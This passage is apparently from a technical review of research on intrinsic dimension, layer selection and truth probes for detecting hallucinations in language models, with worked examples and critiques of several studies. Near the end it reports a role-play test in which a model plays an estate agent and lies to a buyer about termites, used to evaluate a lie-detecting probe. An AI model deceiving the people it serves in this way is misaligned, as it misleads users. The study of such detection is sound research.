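where *d* is the intrinsic dimension. The logarithm of the likelihood of all *N* ratios is *N* ln *d* − (*d* + 1) Σ ln μ, and it is highest where *N*/*d* equals Σ ln μ. This gives

$$d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\left(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1}\right)}$$

If five hidden states have ratios of 1.02, 1.05, 1.10, 1.15 and 1.20, the logarithms of those ratios add up to 0.486, so *d* is 5 / 0.486, or about 10. With ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8, the sum is 4.46 and *d* is about 1.1, close to the value of 1 for points on a line. Real estimates use one hidden state from each of thousands of texts.

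The formula depends on the closest neighbours, so small random differences between hidden states can distort its result. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a variant that compares more distant neighbours, often the 32nd and 64th.

### The high-dimensional phase

Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension in five decoder-only models with 32 layers each, using 20-token extracts from novels, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts. It was in the tens in most layers. In four models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, it began to rise at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20 (63% of the way through the model). In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, it was high from about layer 17 to layer 23.

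Several results connect this phase with language processing. The dimension stayed low at every layer when the researchers shuffled the words, and it was also low in untrained models. In Pythia, the peak grew during training. Texts that were close neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer, so the model was no longer grouping them by surface form.

Cheng and colleagues also trained probes at each layer. Sentence length and the presence of particular words became harder to decode before or during the phase. Three other probes reached roughly their best accuracy during it. They detected swapped neighbouring words, clauses in the wrong order, and a word replaced with a random one, as in "The people needed a sense of chalk and tranquility".

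This is good evidence that the peak reflects something the models have learned about language, but not that it reflects meaning in particular. The probe for swapped words tests syntax, and its accuracy levelled off in the same phase as that of the two semantic probes. All three then mostly stayed accurate in later layers. The peak therefore marks where the information first becomes easy to decode, and we can infer little from it about where, if anywhere, the information is confined.

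Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, found the same general peak in six models and linked it to nested grammar. They compared sentences such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting", extended to four clauses, with versions that use "that" instead of "and". The nested versions had a higher intrinsic dimension, and in most models the difference emerged around the general peak. In four of the six models, removing a layer from this phase disturbed next-token predictions especially for the nested sentences. These results make "the layer of meaning" a poor name for the peak, but they don't show that it is purely syntactic, because nesting also changes what a sentence means. In the nested version, the clause after "that" is what the blacksmith is babbling about.

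An earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues (2023) placed semantic information in the low-dimensional valley after the first peak. Cheng and colleagues consider that study's evidence on language preliminary. They suspect the disagreement is partly due to differences in method, since Valeriani's group averaged over tokens instead of using the last one. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) report that layers with a high intrinsic dimension tend to best predict people's brain responses to language. That fits the idea of abstract processing, but these responses presumably reflect grammar as well as meaning.

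Middle layers also do well in practical tests. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the hidden states of each layer to classify, cluster or rank texts in 32 tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. These tasks measure how well a layer represents what a text is about, not whether the text is true.

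Skean and colleagues also found that prompt entropy, which measures how varied the tokens of a single text are, dips in the middle layers of Pythia. This dip is compatible with a peak in intrinsic dimension, because the intrinsic dimension above compares the last tokens of many texts. The tokens within each text can become more alike while the texts come to differ from each other in more ways.

### Choosing a layer by its first peak

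In the models that Wang and colleagues studied, the intrinsic dimension often peaked twice, once in the intermediate layers and again, usually higher, near the output. They hypothesise that the first peak reflects abstract meaning, which is useful for detecting false answers, and that the second reflects words and other surface details that return as the model prepares its next token. Choosing the layer with the highest dimension would often select the second peak, so they choose the "first effective peak" instead. Their rule looks ahead by *w* layers, seven in the 8-billion-parameter models:

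1. List every layer whose dimension is higher than that of both its neighbours.
2. Going up from the lowest, discard a peak at layer ℓ if the dimension rises at every step from layer ℓ + 1 to layer ℓ + *w* and ends above the peak.
3. Choose the lowest peak that remains, or the lowest peak of all if none does.

Here is an invented curve for a model with 12 layers, with *w* set to 3.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
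|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 8 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 17 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 22 | 18 |

The peaks are at layers 2, 6 and 11. After layer 2, the dimension rises steadily from 10 to 12 to 15, ending above that peak's value of 11, so the rule discards the peak. After layer 6, the dimension falls, so the rule chooses layer 6, although layer 11 has the highest value. The rule is sensitive to small changes. If the values at layers 4 and 5 were swapped, the rise would no longer be continuous and the rule would choose layer 2. In practice, Wang and colleagues found that changing *w* made little difference, except on one question set.

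The researchers tested the rule on five sets of questions, three of which came with a passage containing the answer. For each set, they trained a probe on 9,000 of the model's own answers, which they labelled by string matching and, where that failed, with a second language model. The probe was a small neural network that read the last token of the answer. The table gives the probe's average AUROC on new answers across the five sets, for each of four ways of choosing the layer. "Cut" means that the researchers ended the answer after its first sentence and read the last token of that sentence.

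| How the layer was chosen | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The same, cut | Mistral-7B-Instruct | The same, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effective peak | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Lowest loss on labelled validation answers | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.846 | 0.866 |
| Straightest path from token to token | 0.697 | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.864 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.850 | 0.807 | 0.840 |

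The first peak is clearly a better choice than the highest one. Its lead over validation loss, which means training a probe at every layer and picking the best, is at most 0.007 here. The main practical benefit is speed, with all 32 layers taking about 10 seconds instead of 30. The method still needs labelled answers to train the final probe. In detecting unfaithful summaries on two datasets, the first peak had a larger advantage over validation loss (0.608 against 0.591 for Llama and 0.771 against 0.712 for Mistral).

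Cutting the answer short improved Llama's result by 15 points, more than the 12-point gap between the best and worst of the seven layer-choosing rules in the study. Llama often kept writing until it reached the 30-token limit. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, it began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes". Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, so it gained less than two points.

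Cutting the answers also provides evidence against a close link between intrinsic dimension and truth. Wang and colleagues report that the cut markedly improved detection but hardly changed the dimension at the chosen layers. The shape of the curve may help find a good layer, but the height of the peak evidently doesn't measure how well hidden states separate true answers from false ones.

Wang and colleagues' explanation of the second peak has some indirect support. Cheng and colleagues found that the words of a text became easier to decode again after the first peak, as we would expect if surface information returned. However, Wang and colleagues did not measure any surface property at the second peak, and other studies rarely find that peak so high. It was lower than the first in four of Cheng and colleagues' five models. Baroni and colleagues, who used the same two-neighbour method as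 Wang and colleagues, report a late peak in only three of six models, none of them Llama or Mistral. The high late peak may therefore come from the question-and-answer texts or from instruction tuning, though nobody has checked.

### Does the chosen layer carry meaning?

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tested whether the chosen layer is also good for meaning. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B at that layer and the three layers on either side of it. Five of the eight tests, each on a different question set, concern whether the model's answers are correct. The other three are the random-word test that Cheng and colleagues also used, sorting news articles into four topics, and sorting Wikipedia descriptions into 14 categories such as athlete, animal and building. The correctness column below averages the results for the five question sets.

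| Layer relative to the chosen one | Correctness | Random word | News topic | Wikipedia category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.983 | 0.832 |
| −2 | 0.802 | 0.821 | 0.984 | 0.823 |
| −1 | 0.823 | 0.822 | 0.984 | 0.840 |
| 0 | 0.838 | 0.825 | 0.984 | 0.839 |
| +1 | 0.814 | 0.823 | 0.983 | 0.818 |
| +2 | 0.826 | 0.819 | 0.984 | 0.797 |
| +3 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.983 | 0.775 |

The chosen layer is best or nearly best in every column, and this holds for each of the five question sets separately. Wang and colleagues' figures support a much weaker claim than their conclusion that this is the layer where the model encodes abstract semantic information.

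For two of the three semantic tasks, the choice of layer makes almost no difference. Scores vary across the seven layers by less than 0.1 points for news topic and by 0.8 points for the random-word test. Only the Wikipedia category scores vary enough to show which layers work best, and if anything they hold up better in the earlier layers, while correctness scores hold up better in the later ones. Three layers above the chosen layer, the category probe scores 6.4 points lower and the correctness probe 1.5 points lower. Three layers below it, the drops are 0.7 points for category and 3.4 points for correctness.

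Even that contrast is uncertain, because the correctness scores are erratic. On one question set, the score falls from 0.885 at the chosen layer to 0.792 at the next, then rises to 0.856 at the one after. Hidden states change gradually from layer to layer, so such a jump probably comes from how the probes were trained. The appendix also identifies layers only by their distance from the chosen one. Since the rule can choose a different layer for each dataset, "layer 0" may refer to different layers for news articles and trivia answers.

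The test also covers only seven layers, about a fifth of the model, so it cannot show that meaning is concentrated there. The results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that meaning may be just as decodable ten layers higher. The test has no probe for syntax either. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the probe for swapped words levelled off in the same phase as the semantic probes. If a grammar probe also did best at the chosen layer, the same evidence would support calling it the layer of syntax.

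The three semantic tasks also don't require knowledge of facts. A probe can identify an article's topic whether or not the article's claims are true. The random-word test comes closer, because detecting that "chalk" doesn't fit requires some knowledge of the world. But false answers are seldom that odd. For example, "Toronto" is a sensible kind of answer to a question about where a tower is, even if the tower is in another city.

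Finally, a good layer for detecting false answers is easy to find. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained linear probes on supplied true and false responses in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Probes at the middle layer had an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.952 at the best layer. A rule that reliably selects some intermediate layer could therefore look successful whatever property it is based on. Wang and colleagues' main comparisons do not include a probe at a fixed middle layer, which would show how much the peak itself contributes.

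### Following a sentence's meaning through the layers

Amir Hameed Mir (2025), presenting a method called Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics, makes the bolder claim that the hidden states of true statements move steadily towards the truth through the layers, while those of false statements drift away from it. (The paper's main title, *The Geometry of Truth*, is the same as that of Marks and Tegmark's study.)

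The method averages a text's hidden states at each layer, and a small network maps each average into a new space. A separate sentence encoder turns the text into a vector, which a second small network maps into the same space. The method then tracks the cosine similarity between the two mapped vectors from layer to layer. Mir reports an F1 of 0.92 and an AUROC of 0.96 on 1,000 statements and answers. At the last layer, the average similarity was 0.86 for true texts and −0.29 for false ones.

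Mir calls the encoder's vector the "ground truth", but the paper defines it as an encoding of the text under test. For "Water boils at 150°C at sea level", the "ground truth" is the encoding of that same false sentence. The similarity is low for false texts because the training objective pulls the two vectors together when the label is "true" and pushes them apart when the label is "false". The method is therefore a classifier trained on the labels, and the similarity is its output rather than a measure of distance from the facts.

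The evaluation has further problems:

- The two classes are already far apart at the first layer, where a story about drift would predict little difference. The speed and the directional consistency of the movement between layers do not differ between true and false texts.
- The study held out 200 texts for validation but analysed 500. Unless the others were new, at least 300 of them had been used in training.
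- Balanced accuracy on the validation texts was about 0.73, which is hard to square with an F1 of 0.92.
- One figure shows average similarities of about −0.15 for true texts and −0.20 for false ones, nothing like the 0.86 and −0.29 in the tables.
- The only model with reported results is GPT-2, with 12 layers.

Mir also suggests that early layers encode syntax, middle layers integrate meaning and late layers refine factual alignment. This would directly link where models hold grammar and meaning to hallucination, but the study measured neither syntax nor meaning separately, so it provides no evidence for the suggestion.

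### An experiment that could separate place from mechanism

Even if meaning and signs of falsehood are easiest to decode at the same layers, they could be two unrelated sets of directions in the same hidden states, as word class and topic can be. To find out, researchers would have to measure both and then interfere with each.

The first part would test whether the layers that reveal false answers are the ones that carry meaning. Researchers would train probes for syntax, sentence meaning and correctness at the same token in every layer of one model, each with a control task. The texts should come in pairs that share grammar and topic but differ in truth, like the sentences about Rome, Italy and France. Researchers would then repeat this in models whose high-dimensional phase is at different depths. OPT-6.7B would be useful because its phase starts about ten layers later than in the other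 models Cheng and colleagues studied. If detecting false answers depends on that phase, the best layers for detecting them should also be later in OPT-6.7B.

The second part would test whether the two properties depend on the same mechanism. Researchers would remove the directions that carry sentence meaning, retrain the correctness probe on what is left, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing syntactic directions or the same number of random ones. They would also remove the direction that separates true from false and test whether the model's hidden states still match paraphrases. If neither removal did more harm than the random control, the two properties would have little in common beyond their location.

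Lee and colleagues have already done part of this. They removed the direction from the average true hidden state to the average false one, and the AUROC of a linear probe fell to 0.499. This drop is less informative than it looks, because a linear probe relies largely on the difference between the two averages, which the removal reduces to nearly zero. They did not test whether meaning survived. For the reverse test, which would remove meaning and check whether false answers can still be detected, subtracting a semantic average would not be enough. In the study of DeepSeek-V3, most paraphrases were still identifiable after that subtraction.

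The layer at which researchers remove meaning also matters, because a model presumably has to represent what a sentence claims before it can represent whether the claim is true. Removing meaning at layer 8 might therefore destroy the signal of falsehood at layer 16 even if the two use separate directions. If it did, but removing meaning at layer 16 left the signal intact, meaning would be an input to the signal and not the same thing. The researchers should also let the model produce an answer after each removal, to see whether removing meaning makes false answers more common without harming grammar, and whether the random removal has no such effect.

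## Do models and probes respond to wording and familiarity instead of truth?

Rewording a question can change a model's answer, for example from "Hartford" to "Boston". Rewording a statement can also change how a probe labels it, so that a true statement about Hartford is labeled false when its words come in an unusual order. These two effects need separate evidence, because a model may answer consistently while a probe trained on its hidden states labels statements inconsistently. If a probe responds partly to grammar or to how familiar a name is, the layer where it scores best may not be the layer where the model represents truth.

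### Sentence templates tied to subject areas

"Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" have the same sequence of word classes (adverb, verb, name, participle). A language model may answer "France" to both, according to Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They call a sequence of word classes a syntactic template. They suspect that models learn which templates are common in which subject areas, and then answer based on the template even when the meaning doesn't support that answer.

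To test whether models can learn this, the researchers built the association into training data. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia, such as a place's country or a work's genre. Each kind of fact had its own template, with deliberately neutral wording. For countries, one sentence had the form "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]."

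They then changed the words of the prompts in four ways. They also combined subjects with templates from another area, for example by asking about a place in the wording of the genre template. These are the accuracies for the largest instruction-tuned model:

| Prompt | Keeps the template | Keeps the meaning | Own area's template | Another area's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | yes | yes | 0.94 | 0.40 |
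| Synonyms | yes | yes | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | yes | no | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words of the same classes | yes | no | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | no | yes | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the original wording, the smallest model fell from 0.93 to 0.42 and the middle one from 0.92 to 0.51, so a larger model was not clearly safer.

The result for antonyms fits the theory, since reversing the meaning made no difference. The last two rows fit it badly. Random words in the right template score 0.13 and a paraphrase with a different template scores 0.84, but the first should be high and the second low if the template decided the answer. The Paris example is therefore not typical of these models, which seem to respond to familiar phrases at least as much as to sequences of word classes.

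The neutral wording is also ambiguous, because a "fundamental association" could be any kind of fact. The training set has about two examples per subject. When these concern different facts, the phrasing is the only clue to which one a prompt is about, so a model that relies on phrasing is doing what it was trained to do.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained on this data, using templates from FlanV2, a collection of instructions. They did not know which templates each model associated with which task, so they counted a template as "in-domain" for an item if the model got the item right with it, and as "cross-domain" if not. On a sentiment classification task, accuracy with synonyms was 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain for OLMo-2-7B, and 0.69 and 0.36 for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 in both.

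This sorting rule nearly guarantees a drop, because a prompt that failed will often fail again when a few words change, whatever caused the first failure. GPT-4o-mini's four in-domain scores on this task are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the samples are tiny. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because nobody outside the companies knows whether those models trained on FlanV2. There is good evidence that a model can learn to associate phrasing with a kind of fact, but little evidence that sentence templates cause many false answers in chatbots.

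### The same question in other words

Ordinary rephrasing is better documented. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several versions of each question. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers kept only those that shared less than 80% of their words with the original and passed two checks of meaning. For these checks, they asked GPT-4.1-mini whether both versions requested exactly the same information, and used a separate model to test whether each entailed the other. Human annotators agreed that the meaning was the same for 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs. The 13 models answered without random sampling, so chance in choosing tokens cannot explain why a model's answers differed between versions of a question.

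Average accuracy on factual questions hardly changed. On SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 37.4% averaged over all versions. Average accuracy can stay the same even when many individual verdicts change, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. For GPT-3.5, the most common verdict across the versions differed from the original verdict on 21.8% of SimpleQA questions and 16.5% of TruthfulQA questions.

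Some of those changes did not involve a correct answer, because the graders had a separate label for questions that the model declined to answer. GPT-3.5 got 9.1% of SimpleQA right with the original wording and 6.8% by the most common verdict, so at most 15.9% of questions, the sum of the two, can have gained or lost a correct answer. In the other 5.9% or more, rewording only changed whether the model declined or answered falsely, which is still a serious effect for anyone concerned with hallucination.

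The pattern is similar in multiple-choice tests. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that only a minority of models kept the same choice across all paraphrases of a question, and that several of the most consistent models were inaccurate.

Models often got at least one version of a question right, which Faghih and colleagues take as a sign that they have the knowledge but retrieve it inconsistently. That is plausible, but guessing can produce the same result. A model guessing independently among ten plausible answers would have a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of being right at least once in 30 attempts. Kim and colleagues tried 30 paraphrases, and for the median semantic illusion, Gemma was right on only 17% of them and Llama on 13%. Real paraphrases are not independent guesses, and many questions have far more than ten possible answers,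 so knowledge probably explains a good part of this, although one correct answer in 30 is weak evidence of it.

### What "not" does to a truth probe

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth, so it should also reverse the classification from a probe that tracks truth, but not from one that only detects which words go together. Marks and Tegmark suspected this kind of word association in early layers.

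Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers, reading layers 52, 56 and 60 (87–100% relative depth). They chose late layers because, following the old rule about layer order, they thought the model would probably judge truth only after processing syntax and meaning. Except where the table says otherwise, they tested the probes on a topic that was missing from the plain training statements.

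| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Plain, other topics | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Negated scientific facts | Plain, other topics | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
| Negated scientific facts | Plain, all topics, plus negated ones about companies | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.526 |
| Companies | Plain, other topics | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
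| Negated statements about companies | Plain, other topics | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.555 |
| Negated statements about companies | Plain, all topics, plus negated ones about science | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.567 |

The figures are accuracies, and guessing gives about 0.5. Without negated examples in training, five of the six results on negated statements are worse than guessing. Even at an accuracy of 0.373, the hidden states contain useful information, since reversing the probe's verdicts would make them right 62.7% of the time. The probe had found a real signal, but using it the same way on negated statements usually gives the wrong verdict.

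More training data helped less than one might expect, but for the scientific facts the researchers added only 550 negated statements to about 16,000 plain ones. A probe could ignore negation and still do well on 97% of its training examples.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation in terms of two directions. They read the hidden state of the final full stop at layer 12 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B (38% relative depth), where true and false statements were furthest apart. They approximate the hidden state of a statement about topic *i* as

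$$\hat{a} = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here μ<sub>i</sub> is the topic's average, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction *t<sub>G</sub>* points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction *t<sub>P</sub>* points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

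Suppose that *t<sub>G</sub>* = (1, 0), *t<sub>P</sub>* = (0, 2) and the topic's average is zero. True affirmative statements are at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2). A probe trained only on these could well learn the direction (1, 2). It would give a true negated statement, which is at (1, −2), a score of 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3 and classify it as false. A probe that uses only the direction (1, 0) classifies all four kinds of statement correctly.

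The formula also fits what Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of Llama 2 13B, where the truth directions for plain and negated statements were first opposite, then at right angles and finally aligned. In the formula, these two directions are *t<sub>G</sub>* + *t<sub>P</sub>* and *t<sub>G</sub>* − *t<sub>P</sub>*, and their dot product is

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

This is negative when the polarity-sensitive part is larger, zero when the two are equal, and positive when the general part is larger. On this reading, the general truth signal grows relative to the polarity-sensitive one with depth. Bürger and colleagues fitted their directions at a single layer, so this is an inference from two studies of different models.

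Their method restored generalization to negated statements. Trained on plain and negated statements about five topics and tested on a sixth, it was right 93.9% of the time. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the same statements reached 94.5%, so the balanced training set mattered more here than the special method. The method did better than logistic regression on statements joined by "and" or "or", which were absent from training, but its accuracy there was only 75.1%, against 70.2%.

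After the researchers removed both directions from the hidden states, a new probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones. The hidden states evidently also contain features that correlate with truth within one topic. A probe trained on that topic alone can do well by using these features, which may be one reason Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred so poorly between tasks.

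### Retraining the probe on altered sentences

A probe may fail on negated statements because of how it was trained. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* examines whether the hidden states themselves lose the distinction between true and false by training a new probe on each altered version of the statements and testing it on the same kind of alteration. The study covers ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. The alterations include typos, stray punctuation, translation into French and Spanish, negation, and the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have").

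To measure how unusual an altered statement is, the study uses perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

If a model assigns a probability of 1/20 to each token in a statement, the statement's perplexity is 20. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, statements with a high perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in that data.

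In Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated true from false unaltered statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as typos, punctuation changes and Yoda-like word order raised the statements' perplexity. It fell just as steeply for questions the model could answer correctly, so a correct benchmark answer does not imply that the model's internal representation of truth is robust.

Negation had almost no effect on the retrained neural-network probe. This agrees with Bürger and colleagues' explanation that earlier probes failed on negated statements because of how researchers trained them, not because the model lacked the information.

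The paper's broader conclusion, that truth signals depend on a superficial resemblance to training data, is less well supported. Typos can make a statement hard for anyone to read, so a weaker signal doesn't necessarily mean that the model's knowledge is shallow. Translation lowered the AUROC more than its small effect on perplexity would predict, and resemblance to the training data does not explain this. Natural paraphrases would be the best test, but the study left them out because they are hard to generate reliably.

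The models also differ more than the paper's summary suggests. The slope of AUROC against perplexity was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B and nearly flat, at −0.07, for Gemma 3 4B. The value of −1.53 is puzzling because the slopes are described as standardized. In a regression with one predictor, standardizing both variables makes the slope equal to their correlation, which cannot go below −1. The order of the models may still be meaningful, but not the size of the differences.

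### False answers that look like recall

Familiarity can mislead a probe even when the wording is ordinary. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong, but Obama does have a strong connection to Chicago. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that such an answer looks like a correct one in the model's internal states, because the model produces both by recalling something it has learned about the subject. This kind of mistake is easy to make. The paper itself presents "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as a fact, but Obama taught there and studied elsewhere.

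The researchers call errors of this kind associated hallucinations. An unassociated hallucination does not draw on knowledge of the subject, as when a model that knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston gives her birthplace as Portland. To separate the two, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

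$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

*P* and *Q* are the probabilities before and after blocking, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result ranges from 0, if blocking changes nothing, to at most 1 bit. If only two answers are possible and blocking lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 90% to 50%, the result is about 0.15 bits. A wrong answer counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

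Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 prompts correctly. The rest of its answers were 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations. The researchers trained separate detectors to distinguish each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The table gives their AUROC.

| Signal | Llama 3 8B, associated | Llama 3 8B, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
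| Hidden states of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The last row shows that the number of people who read a subject's Wikipedia page detects unassociated errors nearly as well as a probe does, even though it doesn't measure whether a particular answer is true. A probe could therefore reach much of its score by recognising obscure names, perhaps with the help of features like those for known entities in Gemma 2.

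An overall score can hide this weakness. Associated hallucinations are 16% of Llama's errors here. If one probe had an AUROC of 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest, its AUROC on all errors would be 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93, or about 0.89. Their share is higher for well-known subjects. Cheang and colleagues divide the subjects into thirds by popularity. In the most popular third, 14% of answers were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated ones. In the least popular third, the figures were 1% and 94%.

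The two kinds of hallucination also differ in the later layers. In early layers, the last tokens' hidden states had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 within every group. By layer 25 of 32 (78% relative depth), the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated ones. The researchers explain that the prompt's template still dominates the last token's hidden state when little information about the subject reaches it.

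Part of the resemblance between correct answers and associated hallucinations comes from the sorting rule, which labels an error as associated if it relies on the subject at least as much as the average correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention results, but point out that changing the hidden states directly gave a similar pattern. A training experiment also supports them. They trained Llama to decline when it would otherwise produce an unassociated hallucination. It then declined on 82% of new unassociated cases, but it declined about as often on associated ones (28%) as on questions it had answered correctly (29.5%).

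However, better probes than theirs were available. Their last-token probe used the last layer, which is seldom the best, and was applied before the model had written its answer. Orgad and colleagues got better results from the tokens of the answer itself. A better probe would therefore probably score above 0.69. That score is already above chance, so recall does not account for everything the probe detects.

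### How the scoring flatters a detector

Wording can also distort the labels that decide whether a detector was right. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which compares an answer with a reference by their longest common subsequence of words. It takes the length of that sequence as a share of the answer (precision *P*) and of the reference (recall *R*), and combines the two:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

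Suppose the reference is "Hartford" and the model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". One of its nine words matches, so *P* is 1/9, *R* is 1 and the score is 0.2. The usual cut-off is 0.3, so this correct answer counts as a hallucination. If a detector responded only to the answer's length, flagging it would count as a success.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured the effect by scoring the same detectors twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini judging whether answers were correct. The largest drop was in perplexity's AUROC for detecting Mistral's wrong answers to Google users' questions, which fell from 0.852 with ROUGE-L to 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, calculated relative to the lower score; relative to the ROUGE-L score, it is 31%. On the same questions, a measure related to intrinsic dimension fell from 0.925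 to 0.678, and Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729.

For Llama, the average AUROC of perplexity and semantic entropy was slightly higher with the judge, so the inflation was not universal. Showing the models five example answers first narrowed most of the gaps, presumably because the models then wrote short answers like the references.

Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts agreed with theirs much more closely than ROUGE-L's (0.723 against 0.142 on the paper's measure of agreement). These numbers exaggerate how often ROUGE-L is wrong in general, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed. But simple statistics about answer length matched or beat several of the elaborate detectors, which is hard to explain if those detectors respond mainly to truth.

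The study did not cover trained probes, but they face the same risk earlier, during training, because a probe trained on labels that depend on length can learn length. Results also depend on what counts as an error. *The Illusion of Progress* treats refusals as hallucinations, and Kim and colleagues found that 14 recent methods, taken together, flagged openly uncertain replies more readily than confident false ones. Admissions of uncertainty are easy to detect and do little harm, so counting them as hallucinations makes a detector look better than it is.

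### Evidence for a general truth signal

The best evidence for a general truth signal comes from tests on lies. Bürger and colleagues trained their method on simple statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, then applied it to role-playing conversations. In one, the model plays an estate agent who has to sell a house with termites and tells the buyer it knows of no insect problem. The researchers sorted the replies by hand and found 104 clear cases. An early version of the paper reports that the method classified 95% of them correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression. In the NeurIPS version, the figure for the method is 82%.

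Even 82% is hard to attribute to wording or familiarity. The conversations look nothing like the training statements, and the lie about the termites is as fluent as the truth would be. The method could have been detecting only the incentive to lie, but the researchers report that it detects the lie itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, also found support for a single boundary between true and false, though they say only that it "may indeed exist".

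This evidence and the results on associated hallucinations are compatible if the signal reflects what the model treats as true. The termite prompt contains the truth, so the model's reply conflicts with information it has. When a model wrongly places Obama's birth in Chicago, there may be no such conflict. In that case, even a probe that perfectly detected what the model treats as true would label the answer true. Bürger and colleagues' simple statements cannot show whether a probe detects truth or what the model treats as true, because a model that has learned the relevant facts treats the true statements as true.

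Researchers could test whether the general truth direction reflects what a model treats as true by using facts that the model gets right with one wording and wrong with another. They would write the model's wrong answers as full statements and project the hidden states of those statements onto the direction. If the direction reflects what the model treats as true, it should flag a larger share of the errors that a rewording reliably corrects than of those that no rewording corrects. None of these studies included that comparison.

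### Grammar and truth in the same layers

At layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, whether a statement contains "not" determines which way one of the two truth directions points. Negation is a matter of grammar, so this finding counts against a clean split in which early layers handle grammar and pass their output to later layers that handle facts. The hidden state at layer 12 combines grammar and truth, and a probe has to be trained to tell them apart.

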